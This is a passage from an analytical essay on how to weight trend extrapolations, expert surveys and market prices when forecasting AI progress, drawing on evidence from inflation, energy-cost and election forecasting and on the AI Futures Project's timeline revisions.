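| Best model using Treasury yields | 1.24 | 1.16 |

The economists' surveys had errors about a fifth smaller than the simple time-series model's over the longer period. Models that used yields did worst, beating the simple model in only 8 of 120 comparisons across models, inflation measures and periods. A more elaborate time-series model did better than any survey after 1995, with an error of 0.87, but its error over the longer period was 1.42, so few people would have picked it in advance.

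The surveys were not always the most accurate. They did worse than the simple model on a second measure of inflation, based on consumer spending, which respondents had not been asked to forecast. The Livingston survey, the only one with a long enough record, was also about 5% less accurate than the simple model between 1960 and 1985, when inflation varied much more.

Later work mostly upheld the finding that surveys forecast inflation better than models. *Forecasting Inflation* (Faust and Wright, 2013) found that surveys won a larger comparison, often by a wide margin. The result for prices is less certain, because Ang and colleagues had no direct market forecast of inflation to test. Traders now have inflation swaps, contracts in which one side pays a fixed rate and the other pays actual inflation. The fixed rate is a forecast plus some compensation for risk. *Can We Rely on Market-Based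 Inflation Forecasts?* (Bauer and McCarthy, 2015) found that such forecasts were generally no more accurate than surveys or simple rules.

*The Swaps Strike Back* (Diercks, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) used a longer record and was more favorable to swaps. It compared one-year inflation swaps with a monthly survey of professional forecasters over 218 months from 2004 to 2022. The survey had a slightly lower average squared error, 3.93 against 4.03, but swaps came closer to actual inflation in 56% of the months. The average error for swaps was higher because of a few very large misses in the financial crisis and the first months of the pandemic, when the market was hard to trade in and swap rates implied falling prices. Without the dozen or so months in which swaps forecast deflation, their average squared error was lower than the survey's, 3.68 against 3.99. Anyone could have identified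 those months at the time, but the rule for excluding them was devised afterward, and such rules usually look better than they would have in advance.

Neither method did well. Both had an average squared error of about 4, so they typically missed by about two percentage points, and neither predicted the surge in inflation after the pandemic. Always guessing 2.54%, the average for the whole period, would have given an error of 4.28, barely worse than either, though forecasters couldn't have known that average in advance. The survey forecasts clustered near 2%, while actual inflation varied far more.

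Surveys may therefore be least reliable when things change quickly, as AI does. In the swaps study, too, swaps beat the survey when inflation was above 2%. Surveys did well partly because they asked about exactly the quantity being forecast, which researchers can also do for AI. Swaps did well because they pay out on inflation itself, but no Treasury bond pays out on AI progress. The last row of the table is the closest match to reading AI forecasts from bond yields, and yields are tied far more directly to inflation than to AI.

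### Energy costs

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested expert and trend forecasts of the costs of six energy technologies. They took the expert forecasts from earlier studies, made trend forecasts from the data available in various past years, and compared both with costs in 2019.

The trend forecasts used two rules. Moore's law, in its general form, assumes that cost falls by the same percentage every year. Wright's law assumes that cost falls by the same percentage each time total production doubles. If that percentage is 20%, a product that costs $100 today will cost $80 after one doubling and $64 after two, however long the doublings take.

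The trend models' median forecasts were closer to the 2019 costs than the experts' were, and the models' ranges included those costs more often. But both methods underestimated progress in almost every technology. Verdolini and the other authors think this was probably because policy, social pressure and market forces changed the whole energy sector. For 2030, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models', although the experts had been less accurate.

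Laura Diaz Anadon cautioned in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the study she co-authored covers one period and a set of related technologies. Experts can also overestimate progress. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the U.S. were too low by roughly a factor of three.

Experts may do better when researchers ask them about something they can judge directly. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 study in which experts rated how complex a technology's parts were and how much customizing they needed. The researchers used data on other technologies to convert those ratings into rates of cost decline. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped 83% to 100% with actual costs. The equivalent for AI would be to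 ask practitioners which tasks a computer can check, or how much a model's errors cost to fix, and then use a statistical model fitted to past cases to forecast the date. That would take many past cases, which AI lacks.

AI shares some of the conditions that favored trends over experts. Its progress is measured in series that have improved steadily, and a surge in spending has made many forecasts too low, much as policy did for solar power. But AI's units are much less stable. A watt of solar capacity meant the same thing in 1990 and 2019, while METR's switch to a new set of tasks raised its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon by 55%.

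### How the error of a trend grows

A trend forecast needs a margin of error, and Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived one. They assume that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by a constant amount each year plus a random surprise, and that the surprises add up. If the forecaster estimates the trend from the last m yearly changes and forecasts τ years ahead, then

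average squared error = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where the unit is the square of a typical yearly surprise. The τ in the last bracket comes from surprises that have yet to happen, which add up over time. The τ²/m comes from having estimated the slope wrongly, since a small error in the slope grows with every year of the forecast. The fraction in front allows for having to estimate the size of the surprises too.

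With five past changes, the formula gives:

| Years ahead | Average squared error | Typical error, in yearly surprises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 20 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 60 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 200 | 14.1 |

They backtested the formula with more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. Errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size. They adjusted the formula to account for the tendency of surprises to persist from one year to the next.

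Solar panel prices fell by about 10% a year from 1980 to 2013, when they reached $0.82 per watt. Farmer and Lafond's adjusted formula, fitted to 33 years of data, gave about a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. The same settings imply a median price of about 15 cents in 2030 and a two-in-three chance of a price between 5 and 42 cents, which is a wide range for one of the steadiest trends in technology.

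The two parts of the error are equal when the forecast reaches as far into the future as the data reach into the past (τ = m). Beyond that point, the main risk is a wrong slope. METR's line through models released since 2023 uses about three years of data, so its accuracy for the early 2030s depends mostly on whether the slope is right. A longer record helps if the process has not changed. In Farmer and Lafond's data, forecasts kept improving as they used more history, up to 16 years. People forecasting AI can't count on this, because AI systems have changed so much since 2019.

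The paper gives two other reasons for caution about extending AI trends. Technologies that improved faster also had larger surprises, and even the fastest in the data, DNA sequencing, improved more slowly than METR's time horizons have, though the comparison is loose because cost and task length are different measures. The paper also excludes 13 of its original 66 technologies, including nuclear power, because their costs had not reliably fallen. Its results therefore describe technologies already known to be improving, and the AI benchmarks that attract attention have been selected in a similar way.

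Trend forecasts don't always err in the same direction either. At horizons beyond 11 years, progress in these 53 technologies tended to be slightly slower than the trend, the opposite of what Meng and colleagues found for energy. Forecasters therefore can't assume that trends underestimate AI progress and adjust for it.

### Prediction markets and polls

Prediction markets have their longest record in elections. Joyce Berg, Forrest Nelson and Thomas Rietz compared the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange run by the University of Iowa, with 964 polls taken before the five U.S. presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The market was closer to the result 74% of the time. Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien objected that a poll measures how people would vote that day, while a market price forecasts the result on election day. Early leads usually shrink, and after Erikson and Wlezien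 adjusted the polls for this, the polls were more accurate than the market.

An AI benchmark score measures what a model can do now, just as a poll measures current opinion. Forecasting from either requires many past cases that show how current figures relate to later outcomes. Pollsters have decades of elections to learn from, but there has been no previous AI transformation.

For world events, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, ran a large experiment. They randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to prediction markets or to prediction polls, in which people state probabilities and earn Brier scores. Over two seasons, the participants forecast 261 geopolitical events. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the polls. But polls of people working in teams beat the markets once the researchers had processed the answers in three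 ways:

- They gave recent forecasts more weight than old ones.
- They gave people with better track records more weight.
- They recalibrated the pooled probability to correct its typical errors.

The teams had up to 15 members, according to Penn Almanac's *Prediction Polls More Accurate Than Prediction Markets*. Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* reports that the analysis left out the superforecasters, so the teams' win did not depend on unusually gifted people. The polls' advantage was largest at the start of long-running questions. That favors polls for AI, where the important questions run for years, although "long" in a tournament means months. Forecasters were randomly assigned, which makes this better evidence than any comparison of Metaculus with a betting site, because users of those sites choose where to forecast.

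Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) found in *Are markets more accurate than polls?* that combining market prices with people's stated probabilities gave significantly more accurate forecasts than prices alone. The stated probabilities must have contained information that was missing from the prices.

None of these studies tested contracts on AI, so their accuracy figures can't be assumed to hold for AI contracts. Judging how well AI contracts forecast would require prices recorded months before the answer was known and a survey on the same questions for comparison. Contracts on which company will lead a ranking at the end of the month settle quickly, but the answer is often nearly clear when people trade.

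### Why averages work, and when they don't

Averaging works because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose the true value is 10 and two forecasts are 6 and 12. The forecasts are off by 4 and 2, but their average, 9, is off by only 1. If the forecasts are instead 12 and 16, both are too high, and their average is off by 4 while the better forecast is off by 2. An average is never worse than the worst forecast in it, and it often beats the best one if the errors differ enough. The forecaster also doesn't need to know in advance which method is best.

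Averaging two forecasts helps little when their errors are similar. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared Moore's law and Wright's law on the same technologies and found that in the vast majority of cases they erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. For AI, averaging METR's trend with a trend in coding benchmarks would help about as little. The errors of a trend and a survey of economists should differ more, but on tests that a computer can mark, most surveys and METR's seven-month trend have been too low, so their average would have been too low as well. Even the median forecast in the 2022 tournament did not beat the "same trend" rule.

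The inflation studies disagree about how much averaging helps. Ang and colleagues tried 24 combinations of inflation measures and groups of models, and a simple average beat the single method with the best past record in only six. When they set the weights by past accuracy, the survey of professionals received about 80% of the weight for consumer prices. The survey was already an average of many economists, some of whom presumably used the same models, so adding the models again mostly added their errors. Diercks and colleagues combined swaps and a survey, which were nearly equally accurate, and the best fixed mix was about half of each.

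In principle, weights fitted to past accuracy should beat equal weights, but fitting them adds error. Suppose two unbiased methods have independent errors, with typical sizes of 1 and 1.2. The best mix gives the more accurate method 59% of the weight and has an average squared error of 0.59. Equal weights give 0.61, so the best weights would cut the squared error by only 3%.

A forecaster has to estimate those weights from the methods' past forecasts. With ten past forecasts from each method, the estimated weight on the better one would fall between about 28% and 84% in 19 cases out of 20. At those extremes the average squared error is 0.82 or 0.74, far worse than with equal weights. The ideal weights can also change over time. In the swaps study, the best weight on swaps over a moving ten-year window rose to 70% by the end.

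Track records were useful in the geopolitical tournament because participants answered many questions that resolved within the same season. Forecasters of AI progress have few resolved questions, which is a reason to give roughly equal weight to methods that forecast the same thing.

That last condition is the hardest to meet. Every successful average in these studies combined forecasts of one quantity, such as next year's inflation or the probability of an event. LEAP's median date for AGI, METR's doubling time and the 30-year real yield are different quantities, so averaging them would be meaningless. A forecaster first has to convert each into a probability for the same event by the same date, and the conversion may add more error than averaging removes.

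## How should a forecaster weight the three signals?

Converting the three signals into forecasts of the same event is most of the work, so the weights come late in the procedure:

1. Write down the target and the date, with a rule for deciding whether it has happened. "AGI by the end of 2036, as LEAP defines it" will do. "AGI soon" won't.
2. Turn each signal into a forecast of that target, and list every assumption the conversion needs.
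3. Estimate each signal's typical error, from past forecasts of similar things where there are any.
4. Look for errors that the signals share.
5. Combine the forecasts, staying close to equal weights unless there is strong evidence for unequal ones.
6. Run the same recipe on data from a year or two ago and check that it beats "no change" and "same trend".

Forecasters often overlook conditions in the second step. The AI Futures Project clarified in August 2026 that its dates assume AI companies go as fast as technically feasible. Some of its forecasters had already been assuming this, although its documentation implied the opposite. A forecast of the actual date also has to allow for governments or companies slowing development. The sixth step is impossible for AGI itself, so the best available check is to apply the same steps to shorter-term questions about AI that have resolved.

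### The best weight on two signals

Suppose a forecaster has a trend and a survey, neither of which leans high or low on average. The trend's typical error is a, the survey's is b, and r is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always miss together. The mix with the smallest average squared error gives the trend a weight of

(b² − r·a·b) / (a² + b² − 2·r·a·b)

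and the survey the rest. Take a = 0.4 and b = 0.6, measured in natural logarithms, so that the trend typically misses by a factor of about 1.5 and the survey by about 1.8. If the errors are independent, the trend's weight is 0.36/0.52, or 69%. If r = 0.5, it is 0.24/0.28, or 86%.

| Correlation of errors | Weight on trend | Weight on survey | Typical error of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 31% | 0.33 |
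| 0.25 | 75% | 25% | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 86% | 14% | 0.39 |
| 0.67 | 100% | 0% | 0.40 |

If the trend points to a time horizon of 40 hours and the survey to 20, the combined estimate is about 32 hours with independent errors and 36 with a correlation of r = 0.5 between them. The effect on the error, shown in the last column, matters more. An independent survey cuts the error from 0.40 to 0.33, but one with r = 0.5 barely reduces it.

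Surveys end up in that position when respondents have seen the trend. With these error sizes, the correlation is 0.5 if respondents take three-quarters of their answer from the trend and a quarter from their own knowledge. An equal average of the trend and the survey is then seven-eighths trend. A forecaster who wrongly assumes independence and puts 69% of the weight on the trend will expect an error of 0.33 but get one of 0.40, no better than using the trend alone.

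When the errors of the survey and the trend have a correlation above 0.67, the formula gives the survey a negative weight. In principle this helps, because the survey then exaggerates the trend's errors, and moving the forecast away from the survey cancels some of them. But nobody can estimate the correlation for AI well enough to rely on this, so forecasters should set the survey's weight to zero instead.

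Weighting also cannot remove a bias that both signals share. An S-curve fitted to the 2025 FrontierMath scores predicted about 60% for the end of 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), a member of LEAP's panel reports that he had forecast 32% and was more bullish than most. The best score had reached 94% by September, so any weighted average of the two forecasts would have been at least 34 points too low.

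A simple precaution against badly estimated weights is to average the formula's weights with equal weights, which turns 69% into about 60%.

### Evidence counted twice

AI forecasters look at the same charts and read each other's work. Ryan Greenblatt revised his AGI dates in August 2025 largely because of METR's doubling times, so his dates and METR's trend are not two separate pieces of evidence. The LEAP panelists' forecasts are also not separate evidence from benchmark scores, because the panelists' background notes include recent scores.

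Investors also read what experts and companies say. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic told buyers in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress, so the price they paid two weeks later already reflected some of the company's own forecast. Economists also use crowd forecasts to interpret bond yields. Andrews and Farboodi, for example, sorted model releases by how far the Metaculus date moved, so a forecaster who already uses Metaculus can't treat their result as independent support for the Metaculus forecast.

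The clearest case came in November 2026, when METR published an estimate that the pace of AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that within two weeks the AI Futures Project, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had all published new forecasts. If METR's report justifies doubling the odds of AGI by some date, a 20% chance should rise to 33%, but someone who counted four forecasters' revisions as four separate doublings would reach 80%.

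Agreement between numbers can mislead for the same reason. Cotra calculated how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work for AI to double the pace of progress. Software is only one source of progress, so it would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Software progress depends on both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of the software speedup, or about four to nine times. After allowing for good ideas getting harder to find, she arrived at about ten times, and noted that this fits the roughly twelvefold speedup that staff report.

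Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts both figures. He calculates that if the speedup were even sevenfold, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers that kind of question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of headcount to keep the latest models instead of an older one, which implies a speedup of about 1.3 times. The questions and companies differ, but answers of 12 and 1.3 show how much depends on the wording.

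To avoid double counting, a forecaster can trace each forecast back to its evidence and count that evidence once. Several forecasts based on the same report are still useful, because the spread of their conclusions shows how uncertain the report's meaning is.

### Weights by question

The table gives starting weights for four questions. The rankings in the first two rows rest partly on scored forecasts. The rankings in the last two rows and all the exact percentages are judgments.

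| Question | Trend | Surveys and expert forecasts | Prices | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A benchmark score within a year | 70% | 30% | 0% | Mostly evidence |
| AI developers' revenue in two years | 40% | 30% | 30% | Some evidence, and no clear winner |
| AGI, as LEAP defines it, within ten years | 35% | 55% | 10% | Mostly judgment |
| Transformative growth within thirty years | 15% | 55% | 30% | Judgment |

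Trends have the better record for forecasting benchmark scores. On time horizons, forecasts from METR's four-month trend and LEAP's experts were both too low, the experts' by more. Surveys still get 30% of the weight because the AI Digest's respondents forecast two benchmarks well in 2025. Prices get no weight because no share or bond pays out on a test score.

The choice of benchmark trend can matter more than the weight given to it. In early 2025, Todd was unsure whether the faster pace since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old pace and the new one. The faster pace continued, and his forecasts were too low. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he expected AI to score 23% by the end of 2026, but it reached 53% a year earlier.

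AI revenue has been hard to forecast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion of annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that they passed $100 billion by July. He now thinks his own forecast of $225 billion for the leading developers is too high. Extending the trend over two years is risky because small changes in growth compound. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, which would be a hundredfold in two years. The 45% rise in the third quarter of 2026 is equivalent to growth of about 4.4-fold a year, or 19-fold in two. The 30% weight on prices should include companies' spending plans, which were a better guide than Nvidia's share price after DeepSeek's release.

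For AGI, the trend's weight falls because nobody knows which score marks the threshold, and Naam found that benchmark-based horizons are far longer than those inside OpenAI and Google. Surveys get the largest share because they at least ask about AGI, but this is a weak reason. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, AI researchers' median date for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054, but he reports that AI appears to have solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems in September 2026, two months before the Riemann proof. Prices get 10% because AGI could go on sale without making a bond's payoff worthless.

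Bond prices deserve more weight in forecasts of transformative growth because interest rates should respond to growth itself. But a one-in-five chance of such growth moves the 30-year yield by less than a percentage point, so yields are more useful for limiting a forecaster's confidence than for estimating the probability. Surveys get 55% of the weight mainly because the alternatives are poor. Survey answers differ by 69 years depending on wording, which is a reason to keep the final range very wide.

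An example shows how the steps fit together for AGI by the end of 2036. The median LEAP expert's answers imply about a 20% chance by 2039, so take 15% by 2036. The 10-year yield allows at most about 25% for transformative AI, and with no better conversion available, use that. For the trend, use the forecast of Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project, who in August gave an 80% chance that by January 2035 a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. AI that can replace programmers is not yet AGI. If the chance that it leads to AGI in time is 50%, the trend's forecast is 40%, and the weighted average is

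0.35 × 40% + 0.55 × 15% + 0.10 × 25% ≈ 25%

If the 50% guess about the link between coding and AGI were 30%, the answer would be 19%, and if it were 90%, the answer would be 36%. Swapping the weights on the trend and the surveys gives 30%, so the guess matters more than the weights. Better news about coding would have a small effect, since raising the 80% to 95% adds less than three points.

### How the AI Futures Project changed its method

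The AI Futures Project publishes its reasoning and revises it every few months, so its work shows how practicing forecasters weight evidence. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Update | Main evidence | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Time horizons | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
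| April 2026 | Time horizons, with faster doubling | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Measured speedup of coders, time horizons, revenue | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | METR's estimate for Anthropic | 2027, for a harder milestone | 2027, for a harder milestone |

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland still called time horizons the best single piece of evidence on coding. They also gave a little weight to AI company researchers who expected automation even sooner. They reasoned that if nobody at the companies expected automation by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it.

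By August they had found two large weaknesses in time horizons, described in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite one would do. People also disagree about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially, which can change the date enormously. The team therefore added two measures:

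- Uplift is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. It got the most weight, because the level that corresponds to an Automated Coder is clearer and its growth looks closer to exponential.
- Revenue is the leading developer's annualized revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The team assumed it would grow five- to sevenfold a year, because it expected a slowdown.

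Time horizons remained one of the inputs because researchers can measure them better than uplift and they relate more directly to coding than revenue does.

In the simple version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, meaning engineers work twice as fast. He assumed that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubles every five months and that an Automated Coder needs an uplift of 20. The gain therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, giving a date of May 2028.

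The starting uplift is uncertain. METR's follow-up trial of developers found uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considers too low, while an April survey of Anthropic staff found an uplift of 4. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would delay the forecast date by about a year, and starting from 1.04 would delay it by almost two.

The growth rate also relies on staff reports of uplift, which rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The team argued that bias in these reports would not distort the growth rate if it stayed constant. But the earlier figure was the median of a group chosen for heavy use of Claude Code, and the later one was a geometric mean from a different survey. Adding uplift therefore replaced a measured trend that was hard to convert into a date with one that is easy to convert but rests largely on self-reports.

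Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date, and this made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one person chose the parameters for them all and they all rely on one model of how AI capabilities grow. The team acknowledged that it might have leaned unconsciously toward its existing views, though it tried not to look at the results while choosing the parameters. Its three forecasters also used the same model and data, but their medians still ranged from November 2027 to January 2030. Lifland's was the latest, partly because he allowed for undiscovered mistakes in the model.

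Less than three months later, the model failed a test. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that METR's findings imply AI had sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical rate. Even the most aggressive August forecast had put the chance of that happening by November below 4%. The forecasters now all expect that, if nobody deliberately slows development, 2027 will bring AI that a company would rather rely on than its human researchers. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

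To get there, they kept the old model but discarded every simulated future that did not match the 1.7 figure. The remaining futures had a median date of February 2027. Also requiring a match to a pace of 1.2 in May gave a later date, and simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. More than 96% of the simulations did not match the 1.7 figure, so the answer depends heavily on a few unusual ones.

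One objection to revising a model this often is that each version fits the latest news and none lasts long enough to build a track record. In the April update, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 brought Kokotajlo's date forward in two ways. It contributed to a faster estimated doubling time, and it impressed him enough that he cut the required 80% time horizon from three years to one. At a doubling every four months, the second change alone moves the date about six months earlier.

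Tadepalli argues that people revised their dates too quickly after METR's report and that their revisions were suspiciously one-sided. METR did not rule out that Anthropic had used more computing power for experiments. He estimates that using twice the usual amount would make progress 1.24 times as fast with no help from AI. He also points out that Google's new models have caught up with its rivals', although Google's figures on automated research look closer to OpenAI's than to Anthropic's. The report covers only AI research, so it gives no reason to change one's mind about whether an AI that excels at research would soon excel at everything else.

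The team had good reason to replace its old model, which gave only a 4% probability to what happened. Three of its staff also did well in the 2025 forecasting survey, ranking 10th, 16th and 41st among 413 people, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. But people who are good at forecasting next year's benchmarks may not be good at forecasting when superhuman AI researchers will arrive, and the new model has not yet passed a test that the old one failed. The team listed possible reasons for the old model's failure but could not settle on one.

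The objection would be much weaker if forecasters kept scoring each old version alongside the new one. A simpler model is also a useful check. In February, Thomas Kwa of METR published a model with only eight parameters, adapted from the AI Futures Project's. Kwa's model put 99% automation of AI research at about 2032. When a complicated model gives a date five years earlier than a simple one, the forecaster should find out which extra assumption accounts for the gap.

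### When to change the weights

A forecaster should change a signal's weight when its error changes, not merely when the signal moves. The title of METR's November update describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The wide interval around Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon amounts to a typical measurement error of about 0.64 in natural logarithms. If this error is independent of the trend's 0.4 error in the earlier example, combining the two raises the trend's typical error to 0.76. Under the formula, the trend's weight against an independent survey then falls from 69% to 39%. If new tasks narrow the interval, the weight should go back up.

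Surprises should also shift weight between forecasting models, but only as far as the evidence is reliable. A forecaster might give 80% weight to a model that put a 4% chance on the pace METR found, and 20% to a rival that put 40% on it. If the finding is certain, the first model's weight falls to 29%. If METR had a 20% chance of finding that pace even when it wasn't real, the weight falls only to 64%. This is why Anthropic's redactions matter. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to read it.

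A single surprise can be ordinary variation. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* treats two models that beat expectations as a modest reason to revise a forecast, because some models will always be larger jumps than others. It gives more weight to Claude Opus 4.6 then beating expectations as well. A run of misses in one direction suggests the forecast's slope is wrong.

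The same evidence can justify revising one forecast more than another. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) revised his view strongly toward AI soon automating AI research, but only moderately toward progress then continuing to accelerate until it reached superintelligence.

A forecaster should give trends less weight when the answer depends on politics. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) gives the example of *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. It was mostly right that chatbots would become agents and that training runs would grow enormously, but mostly wrong about AI propaganda and about the internet splitting into ideological camps. AI 2027 also wrongly forecast that China would centralize its AI laboratories by mid-2026. Benchmark trends can't show whether voters will block data centers or whether the United States and China will negotiate, so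 the 70% in the first row of the table would be far too high for such questions.

A forecaster's range of dates should usually narrow as data arrive. One member of the AI Futures Project expected the range to shrink on average, but to shrink least when progress disappoints, because the remaining uncertainty then spreads over more years. A forecaster who moves a date later should therefore expect to widen the range. One who moves it earlier should check that the range narrowed because of new evidence, not because several people cited the same report.
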